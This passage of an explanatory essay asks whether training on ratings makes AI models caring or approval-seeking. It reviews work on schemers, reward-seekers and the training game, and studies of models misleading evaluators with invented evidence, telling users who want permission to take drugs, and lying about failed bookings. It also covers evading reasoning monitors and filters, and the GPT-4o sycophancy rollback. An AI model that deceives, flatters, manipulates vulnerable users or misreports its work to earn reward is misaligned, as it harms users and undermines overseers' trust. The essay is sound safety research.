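A reward-seeker aims at the middle of this line. A schemer aims at the right-hand end, such as long-term power, but has to earn reward because training would otherwise remove it. Motives that aim further left can also do well in combination. An urge to pass every test, including the faulty ones, and an urge to please the reward model might together earn as much as reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris call such mixtures kludges. In their simplified picture, the best reward-seekers, schemers and kludges all get the highest possible reward, so differences in reward can't determine which of them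 training produces.

A chat assistant is trained on ratings instead of tests. Its reply affects both the rating and the patient's welfare, but her welfare doesn't affect the rating. Care still gains influence whenever the reply that is best for her is also rated highest. When another reply is rated higher, care is rewarded less than motives aimed at the rating. Mallen and Shlegeris say the same of any motive that developers intend but reward imperfectly.

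When several motives fit the training equally well, other factors determine which one forms. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors implicit priors. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a large collection of habits, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Habits are faster because they don't require working out what a grader wants. There are far more possible long-term goals than versions of reward-seeking, which would favour schemers, though the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which ones networks tend to learn. A schemer's distant goal may also fade during training because it goes unused, leaving a plain reward-seeker. Care has advantages too, since developers tell the model at length which motives they want it to have, and pre-training supplies many examples of them.

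Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to have exactly the motives that would get the most reward, because training stops well short of the highest possible reward. They think many models finish reinforcement learning without cheating in ways that would have been rewarded, simply because the models never tried them. They also suggest that the intended motive could survive alongside a few unintended ones that increase reward where it falls short. For example, an assistant might care about the patient and also habitually open with praise. It could score nearly as well as a reward-seeker and would be much safer to rely on.

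A scheming model can even have a kind goal. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, reportedly schemes in certain contexts on behalf of animal welfare. A model that cared about patients could likewise flatter its graders during training to keep that concern from being trained away.

### What a clean test leaves open

*Redwood Research's Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, argues that reward-seeking is only one kind of fitness-seeking, which means wanting to be selected or wanting something that leads almost directly to being selected. Some fitness-seekers might want the highest reward for a whole task, and others only for the current action. An influence-seeker wants to shape what the released model does and will give up reward to do so.

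In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believes them should accept, even if it knows they may retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker declines because accepting could keep it out of the released model. A caring model also declines. So if developers detect a reward-seeker and keep training until the model declines, they may have produced a caring model, an influence-seeker, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers.

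Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives, and the mixture could matter most when nobody is watching. A model that mainly wants to do well in training but also cares a little about people might act on that care once it is confident that training is over. A weak desire for power could affect its behaviour in the same way. Other models might act as though they were in training no matter how strong the evidence that they are not, so their weaker motives would rarely affect what they do.

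Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers into their code to pass tests, or play down problems in their work. It says this misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent. These examples come from scored tasks, so they are weaker evidence about how a system would behave in a conversation with a patient.

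### How quickly could care lose its lead?

Suppose that care produces 90 per cent of a model's replies and approval-seeking produces the other 10 per cent. Suppose also that the two motives lead to the same reply and the same reward in 95 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining 5 per cent the approval-seeking reply receives 0.6 more reward. Approval-seeking then has an average advantage of 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03.

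Suppose each step reweights the two motives by the exponential formula for RLHF, with β, here the step size, set to 1. After t steps of this exponential update,

odds of approval-seeking = (1/9) × e^(0.03t)

The log-odds of approval-seeking rise by 0.03 per step, so it takes about 73 steps to gain the ln 9 (about 2.2) needed to cancel care's nine-to-one lead. After 150 steps, approval-seeking produces 91 per cent of all replies, including replies to requests such as converting a recipe, for which it never earned any extra reward.

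Without cases where care and approval-seeking conflict, approval-seeking has no advantage and the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of care. If graders penalise flattery by 0.6 instead of rewarding it, those odds grow to about 80 to 1 in the same 73 steps.

So far, approval-seeking has meant flattering everyone. A model that plays the training game flatters only the graders who reward it and is honest with the rest. The table shows how many steps it takes for care to lose its lead in each case.

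| Graders in conflict cases | Advantage per step, flattering everyone | Advantage per step, playing the training game |
|---|---|---|
| All reward flattery | +0.030 (73 steps) | +0.030 (73 steps) |
| Half reward it, half punish it | 0 (never) | +0.015 (146 steps) |
| One in ten rewards it, the rest punish it | −0.024 (never) | +0.003 (732 steps) |
| All punish it | −0.030 (never) | 0 (never) |

Good graders can make flattery score worse than care, but a model that plays the training game perfectly will still score at least as well as one that cares. This is a numerical illustration of Cotra's third premise.

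However, perfect play is a demanding assumption. Suppose one grader in ten is lenient and rewards flattery, and the model recognises nine-tenths of these lenient graders. Flattery then increases the model's total reward only if it mistakes fewer than one in ten of the strict graders for lenient ones.

### Will training find the motive that pays best?

The exponential update gives a rare motive the same boost to its log-odds as a common one. Reinforcement learning on language models works from sampled replies, and a motive that rarely produces a reply gets few chances to earn anything. *Geodesic's Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from an AI safety research group, uses a rule that reflects this. Each motive has a score that determines its share, and the score changes by

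step size × current share × (its reward − average reward)

Under this rule, the nine-to-one lead disappears after about 221 steps instead of 73. If approval-seeking starts at 1 per cent, it needs about 1,800 steps to catch up, compared with 153 under the exponential update. The motive with the higher reward still becomes dominant eventually, but training may stop before then.

The same rule may explain how one behaviour can crowd out another that earns equal reward, as happened with the formats of maths solutions. While the model still sometimes fails, the motive that starts out more common becomes even more common, because training samples it more often. When each update uses only a few samples, chance in the first steps can determine which motive becomes dominant.

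A behaviour that earns more reward can even become rarer during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models for which one action, the key, usually worked, and another, the hammer, was seldom the right choice. Reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Thoughts about graders might disappear in the same way if honest replies usually did well and the model hardly ever tried anything else.

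This supports an objection based on path dependence, the idea that what a model learns early limits what it can learn later. Adults catch children who steal because the children are bad at it, and most of those children grow up not to steal even when they could get away with it. Similarly, a model whose clumsy early attempts at manipulation earned low scores might never try skilled manipulation. In the *Appendices* to her argument, Cotra replies that early training could instil many other attitudes instead, and that an aversion to deception might not survive if deception were steadily rewarded. She also points out that a model that has read many papers about reinforcement learning before its own begins is not much like a child.

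Her last point shows only that a model can think of the grader early on, and the share of its replies that begin that way still matters. Mallen and Shlegeris find path dependence plausible and accept that their framework would predict little if path dependence were strong.

Cotra also says that to shift her view, researchers would have to predict, repeatedly and in different domains, the particular way training fails to find the highest-reward use of an ability the model already has. The result with the key and the hammer is a small example of such a failure.

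### Do motives compete as whole units?

The toy calculation gives each motive a single share that applies in every situation, so rewarding flattery in 5 per cent of cases ends up making approval-seeking dominant in the rest as well. If a model can learn which situations reward each motive, approval-seeking may dominate only where the two conflict, with care still guiding behaviour everywhere else.

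The models that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles kept both of their strategies in this way, even when 90 per cent of the training puzzles suited working forwards. Working forwards became much more common overall, but only because it suited more of the puzzles. Similarly, if flattery increases across a whole training run, the model could have learned when flattery is rewarded without becoming less caring in general. It may still flatter the patient, because flattery may be rewarded in response to a request like theirs.

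Variety in training may work against such a division. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which attempts at a task rely either on reasoning about reward or on skills specific to that task. Practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, then adding environments eventually makes such reasoning dominant, and enough variety can do this even if the reasoning is very unlikely at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect variety to have this effect, but because a general motive works immediately in an unfamiliar environment, where a collection of habits doesn't help.

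Care, like approval-seeking, is a general motive. It can guide a model in any conversation, including one with a patient whose wording doesn't trigger any habit the model has learned. It offers less guidance on an automatically marked programming exercise, where there may be nobody to help. The mix of training tasks may therefore affect which motive training favours.

### When care costs nothing

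Working out what a grader wants takes effort, and one reader of *Physics of RL* objected that its model leaves this effort out. In the toy calculation, a loss of 0.03 per reply would cancel the advantage of approval-seeking. The loss could come from a length penalty, or from mistakes made while the model was thinking about the wrong thing. When only one grader in ten rewards flattery, a loss of 0.003 would be enough. A model could avoid most of this loss by considering the grader only when it noticed a likely conflict, but then it would need some other motive to guide the rest of its replies. In unfamiliar tasks, approval-seeking could instead take less effort, since working out what the grader wants may be quicker than learning each task's own tricks.

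The drawbacks of approval-seeking matter most when care alone already earns full reward, because approval-seeking then has no advantage to offset them. Cotra suspects that even then a model would be more likely to end up playing the training game, but she doesn't argue for this. In a model that learned from kind examples, care would start out stronger, and Geodesic's result suggests that rewarding both motives equally would strengthen it further relative to approval-seeking. Geodesic also suggests that training might favour an honest motive over a scheming one, because a schemer sometimes defects and so produces the rewarded behaviour less reliably. It is unknown how much of real training rewards care and approval-seeking equally. Developers can increase the amount by correcting the reward, or by changing the model's instructions during training to ask for whatever behaviour earns reward.

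Even where care earns less reward, training may change the model's beliefs rather than its motive. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-meaning coding model that loses reward because it won't write the expected answer to a faulty test into its program. Training might make the model want to cheat, or it might teach the model that its developers wanted the answer written in all along. Similarly, an assistant that kept losing reward for warning people who stop a medicine could come to believe that they need encouragement instead. It would then tell the woman "You've got this!" because it cared about her. Good evidence about withdrawal could change this assistant's answer, whereas an approval-seeker would change its answer only if it expected graders to reward a different one.

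## Does a drive for approval make humans care, and would it work in an AI?

People also learn from approval. Parents praise and scold them, friends admire or tease them, and most people still come to care about others, at least some of the time. This suggests that approval can produce care, but the implications for AI depend on how that happens in people. According to shard theory, rewards strengthened whatever thoughts came before them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, finds that explanation unsatisfying. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that the human brain has an unusual kind of reward that most AI training lacks.

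### Two innate rewards

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes two of the resulting rewards, both of which concern other people. Sympathy Reward is positive when a friend or an admired person seems to feel good and negative when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward works the same way but responds to what others feel while they are thinking about you. If Zoe is looking at you and seems pleased, you feel pleased too, so you come to want Zoe to like you and what you do.

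Byrnes thinks a single brain circuit produces both rewards and also makes people enjoy their enemies' suffering. Nobody has found this circuit. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which proposed it, calls its specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Sympathy Reward has some bad effects, even though it sounds like care. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, so people can relieve their own discomfort by helping or by looking away. Sympathy can also lead people to put making someone feel better now ahead of what is good for them later, which is the mistake in telling the woman with the antidepressant "You've got this!" It can also lead people to override others' wishes, as in Byrnes's example of slipping a magical antidepressant into unhappy people's drinks without their consent. He thinks sympathy pushes people towards such acts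 and Approval Reward usually holds them back.

Approval Reward also makes people seek credit and status and avoid blame. But Byrnes traces much of what people call conscience to it, including pride in following rules when nobody is watching. If he is right, wanting approval helps produce care in humans rather than only competing with it.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes uses fear of spiders to explain how this could happen. Genes can build a circuit that detects the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind your back. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, you could close your eyes and feel better, and soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes that the brain's reward system learns to respond to thoughts that resemble the original trigger, so believing that a spider is nearby produces a real negative reward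 and the fear lasts.

Approval can work the same way. If you realise an hour later that someone's confusing remark was a compliment, you get the reward then, even if you are alone. Imagining what your friends would think of you also produces a reward, and Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day. He uses it to explain how people carry out long plans. For example, someone saving for a car feels proud of saving today, months before she has it.

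Byrnes argues that this reward can even respond directly to what a person wants, whereas in an ordinary artificial agent, wanting something is useful only because it helps the agent get it. If the people you admire would admire you for wanting to be kind, then wanting to be kind feels good, and kindness becomes part of how you see yourself.

Imagining how someone else would judge them can therefore help people keep caring when the person they are helping disapproves. Suppose a friend of the woman with the antidepressant urges her to ring her doctor and gets an irritated look. The friend loses some of the woman's approval, but she may still feel proud because she imagines a nurse she respects approving of what she did.

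However, this kind of pride depends on whom a person admires, and those people may value ruthlessness. A person may also be able to manipulate their own pride. One reader of Byrnes's essay reported replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character of their choosing and then feeling proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a way the mechanism can fail without the person deceiving anyone else.

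### Rewards for visible behaviour

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice that the robot has followed a rule. He expects the robot to learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules" but to take no pride in following them. The button has to be secret because a robot that saw it might come to want it pressed.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. This includes RLHF, whose reward model sees only the text. The paper's central argument is that such a reward can punish only the lies that someone catches. No supervisor catches every lie, so the reward consistently favours honesty when a lie would be caught, but only inconsistently favours honesty in general.

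In his view, setting traps doesn't solve this. A prisoner whom guards punish several times for trying to escape learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free. If a riot later leaves the gates open, he will probably leave.

A small calculation shows the contrast. Suppose a lie brings a benefit b, the chance of being caught is c, and being caught costs p. For an agent that feels no shame, the lie is worth

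b − cp

For a person who feels shame s at the thought of lying, it is worth

b − cp − s

Suppose the benefit of lying, b, is 1 and the penalty for being caught, p, is 20. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, lying is worth −1 to the shameless agent, so it stays honest. At 1 per cent, lying is worth 0.8, so it lies. For a person whose shame reduces that value by 2, lying is worth −1.2, so she stays honest. This assumes that her shame doesn't fade as the chance of being caught falls.

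Byrnes reaches a conclusion close to Cotra's, and one of the same objections applies. He accepts that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. He doesn't claim that RLHF has made today's models want to escape. RLHF makes fairly small changes to a model that gets most of its abilities from pre-training, and it mostly rewards short tasks. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which he thinks gradually dilutes the good behaviour learned in pre-training. He still thinks the dilution has some way to go, judging by the title of a July 2026 post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

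### What happened when adults rewarded toddlers

Psychologists have tested whether rewarding helpful children makes them more helpful. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult at a desk drop a pen or a paper ball and reach for it without success. When toddlers picked it up and handed it back, the adult gave one group a cube that made a toy jingle, saying "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised a second group, and took the object from a third without a word.

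After a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The adult kept dropping things, but the child now had to leave an attractive musical toy to help.

| Earlier response to helping | Share of later trials in which children helped |
|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The children who had received cubes helped significantly less than either other group. Warneken and Tomasello interpret this as an overjustification effect, in which a reward replaces an existing motive. They suggest that a child who is offered a reward may begin to see helping as a way to get it.

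The researchers had thought praise might increase helping. It didn't, but it also did no detectable harm. They suggest that praise usually endorses a child's own motive instead of supplying another one. They add that, according to some theories, praise would also undermine that motive if a child helped only to be praised.

Each group had only 12 children, all of whom had already shown that they were willing to help. Eighteen others never reached the second phase, most because they wouldn't leave their parent or never helped. The researchers suggest that material rewards might benefit children who start with little inclination to help.

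Later work mostly supports the finding about material rewards. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested 96 children in two studies. A child and a puppet worked together to get marbles, but the child received three and the puppet one. Some children got a small gift for evening out the split, some got praise and some got neither. Once the gifts stopped, the children who had received them shared less. In one test in the first study, none of them shared at all, though few children in the other groups did either. They might have been retaliating because the puppet had stopped giving them gifts, so in the second study the experimenter gave the rewards, and the effect remained.

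In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a Colombian replication with four-year-olds, none of the rewarded children stopped helping. Only two children stopped completely in the original study, and both had been rewarded with cubes, so counting the children who stop is a crude measure of the effect.

Rewards can also increase helping while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* (2021) cites an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. Praise sometimes has a lasting benefit. Ulber and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Grusec and Redler, in which children aged five to eight gave more of their winnings to poor children if an adult had earlier praised their generosity or helpful character.

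### Does care come before the wish for approval?

Toddlers seem to help before they care much about their reputation. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarises evidence that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them. They also help people who haven't noticed that they need help. *The roots of human altruism* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2009) argues that children start with an inclination to help and that social feedback shapes it later.

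But a toddler in a laboratory has already had many months of feedback at home. In *Happily Unhelpful* (2018), parents ranked praise among the main reasons their young children helped. One mother said her 23-month-old's help was usually unhelpful but that she praised him anyway. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (2021) notes that current theorists give more weight to such experiences. So the experiments can't rule out that approval contributes to early helping.

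Psychologists also disagree about how children come to follow rules for their own sake. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that lead people to pick up the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. A common view is that humans inherit mechanisms specialised for this, but Cecilia Heyes disputes it in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* and offers an account based on cultural evolution.

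This disagreement matters for AI because a model trained on a culture's writing might acquire more moral motivation if people get much of theirs from that culture. If theirs depends on an innate reward, the writing contains only the results of that reward.

### Three kinds of future AI

Byrnes considers three ways that AI with broad human-level abilities might work. One is that it will be a language model. Language models imitate people, so they already behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists think the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't know which side is right ("Beats me") and says he can't take part in the debate because he doesn't expect language models to reach broad human-level abilities.

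Byrnes expects it to come instead from reinforcement learning agents that work more like a brain. They would have no Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. The last possibility is an agent that simply maximises some measure of value, and he doubts Approval Reward could fit into one at all.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if programmers built these rewards into a brain-like AI. Sympathy Reward alone might lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because that would produce a great deal of pleasure. Approval Reward might restrain it by making it proud of respecting people's wishes. But human conscience may depend on at least a slight chance of being caught, and a sufficiently powerful AI would have no chance of being caught. In the earlier calculation, shame would shrink along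 with that risk.

Byrnes argues both sides of this question. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught, which suggests that he fears exposure. But he also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest. One man's introspection is weak evidence, though, and he thinks some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power only if they develop in the right way.

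One way to develop a virtue is to seek the approval of people who admire it, but Byrnes distrusts this route for AI. Suppose an AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh may approve of honest answers and also of some dishonest ones that he believes, so the rewarded answers have his approval in common, not honesty. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty. He prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake, such as resolving confusion, and hopes that this enjoyment would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He admits that this plan is convoluted, and he has strong doubts that Approval Reward would work in such an AI at all.

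### What a language model can copy

Ordinary training gives a language model neither of these innate rewards. Its score doesn't rise simply because a user is better off or because the model imagines someone it admires approving of its answer. AI judges that read a model's written reasoning come closer to rewarding thoughts, but they can reward only the thoughts the model writes down.

The experiments with toddlers don't fully apply to language models either. The adult told the children that the cube was payment, whereas a language model never receives its reward as an input. In an older study that Ulber and colleagues describe, children who expected a prize for drawing later drew less, while an unexpected prize made no difference. A model that doesn't think about graders somewhat resembles the children who got an unexpected prize, but one that reasons about what a grader wants is more like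 the toddlers working for cubes.

Even then, the standard update rule has nothing like overjustification. In the earlier toy model, rewarding a good warning could strengthen guesses about the rater, but it never weakened concern.

A model can copy the results of both human rewards, including a friend's worry, a nurse's shame at keeping quiet and a flatterer's wish to be liked. According to Byrnes, people's desires fade if they stop predicting reward, and pride lasts because imagined approval keeps rewarding it. A model has no such private source of reward. Its copied conscience may persist after training because its parameters no longer change, but during training nothing offsets the raters' scores when they favour flattery.

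## What happened when language models were trained on people's reactions?

If people make predictable mistakes when they score a model's answers, training on their scores should make the model better at winning approval without making it more useful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using problems with known answers so they could compare the answers people approved of with the correct ones.

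### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, that had already learned from example answers. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they looked at how people check code. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

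For each task, people judged answers to 250 problems without knowing whether the model had written them before or after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument and could look at the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| What earned reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
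|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: predicted Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models answered correctly. When the reward was based on judgments of similar arguments, readers misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, more than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

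Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One reader accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The programs it wrote also became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator thought of, but 26.8 per cent of the full set. Its counterpart from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but was clear enough for the evaluator to spot the error.

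The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Reinforcement learning as such wasn't the problem either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

The results may not carry over to stronger models or to evaluators with more time. It is also unclear how much of the passage the model saw. Wen and colleagues describe it quoting fragments selectively, but they list only the question and the possible answers as its training input. If the model couldn't read the passage, it could do little but make up evidence, whereas with the text it might have learned to read better instead.

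None of this shows that a model knew it was misleading anyone. A habit of citing statistics and sounding consistent would have won the same approval, whatever the model understood about its readers. Wen and colleagues also tested the programming model with a probe similar to one that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. That model may have had no internal sign of deceit, or the probe may have been designed to detect the wrong one.

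### Users who wanted permission

Wen's evaluators wanted correct answers, but users sometimes want permission to do something unwise. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated reactions from such users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users because training on real people's reactions would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

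The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and initially behaved well in most of the tests. In each round, the model replied to situations drawn from about 128,000 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most settings, a second copy of the same model was given a description of what a user wanted and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then used KTO, a training method that doesn't need good and bad examples to be paired, to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

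| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Is tempted by drinking, gambling, theft or violence and wants support for it | To encourage the user and stop mentioning the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as neglecting medication | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
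| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political position | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called her plan "clever" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

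The researchers designed these users so that pleasing them conflicted with helping them. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking setting, the assistant's instructions stated that users couldn't see errors, which made lying easy to discover. In the advice setting, users who took the risk then had a good experience and could reward the chatbot for it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users would reward such replies. The real people in Cheng and colleagues' study had only a modest preference for supportive replies. But if users do reward harmful encouragement, a fairly simple training method can overcome a model's earlier safety training.

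### Two users in a hundred

Most people who want to stop gambling would presumably not reward a chatbot for urging them on. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Most now wanted the chatbot to advise them against the harmful act, while a minority still wanted encouragement. Each conversation began with notes, labelled as the AI's memory, that described the user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot if they were in the minority, and as independent otherwise.

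Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. A hypothetical example shows how this can raise ratings. If most users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, and the vulnerable 2 per cent do the reverse, giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 7.88. Giving each group the response it prefers raises the average to 8. A company tracking only that average would see a rise of 0.12 and no sign that anyone had been harmed.

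Standard tests didn't reveal the harm either. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change when all the users in training were vulnerable, and they didn't change when only 2 per cent were. These tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

This resembles Cotra's prediction that a model playing the training game would flatter only the graders who reward it. But the model could have behaved this way without reasoning about graders. In a variation with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to treat the two groups differently. Liking red doesn't suggest that someone wants encouragement to drink, so the model must have learned the connection from the rewards. A habit of encouraging people who like red would explain its behaviour.

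The model learned this faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful, so it would learn more slowly that harmful replies earn reward. If so, the original model at least tended to protect vulnerable people, and perhaps had some care for them, but this only delayed the change.

In another variation, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. The model misidentified some people who would have rewarded honest advice and gave them dangerous advice.

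A model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about failed bookings when tested in the booking setting, which suggests that training changed more than a set of narrow habits. The model may have acquired a general tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Or the new training may just have weakened its earlier safety training, which would have a similar effect without adding any motive.

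Paid raters are usually harder to exploit individually, because the model has no information about the person who will rate its answer. An assistant that remembers its users might learn from earlier conversations that the woman with the antidepressant resents caution, and say "You've got this!" only to users like her.

### The reasons the model gave

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. Ten per cent of the users in its training had been vulnerable. Because its reasoning was otherwise vague, they instructed it to keep asking itself why it wanted what it wanted.

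In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner called Pedro, three days off methamphetamine and too tired to work, asked whether to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model reasoned about the danger of relapse and suggested exercise or meditation. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small hit, after reasoning that he needed the drug to keep his job and that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

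In nearly all the harmful cases, the model justified its advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, often while planning to manipulate them. It rarely stated an openly harmful aim, such as keeping power over the user. A monitor that searched the reasoning for thoughts about ratings could easily have missed the problem.

If training had changed only the model's beliefs about what helps people, strong evidence of danger should still have changed its advice. Williams and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In another, it misread the notes to mean that he would die without it.

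This counts against sincere but mistaken care. The researchers call it motivated reasoning, because the model finds a justification for whatever training rewarded. But they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Since training had rewarded only replies, the model may have been producing a respectable reason for a reply it was already likely to give, which would be consistent with either habit or approval-seeking.

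### Safety data and a filter

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix examples from publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely decreased. But it scored better on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the method had worked.

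The other was a filter, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed it from training if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried versions of the filter based on a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples in training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

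The filter failed differently across settings. In therapy and politics, it caught most harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking. A traveller worried about monkeys in Bali, for example, might hear about other destinations and never learn that the flight search had failed. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

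GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, and a better one would probably detect more of the steering. The borderline cases might be harder to fix, because the model learned more from those examples than the judge could detect in any one of them.

All these conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Their results therefore don't show whether an assistant would learn to change a user's expectations over months.

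### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o involved real users, though cause and effect are harder to establish. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

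OpenAI found that the updated model, besides complimenting users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* includes a reply, similar to the cheerful answer to the woman with the antidepressant, that praised a user who had stopped taking medication.

OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account lists the new reward from users' clicks as one of several changes, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company says user feedback probably amplified the shift and memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does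 so in general.

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up signal changed, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from users' clicks. The episode is consistent with the theory that training amplifies a modest bias in the reward. It also suggests that the balance between rewards matters more than whether user feedback is included, since a strong enough opposing signal had apparently kept earlier versions from flattering so much.

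User approval influenced both the update's training and OpenAI's decision to release it. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no pre-release test measured. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because they may like it for being sycophantic.

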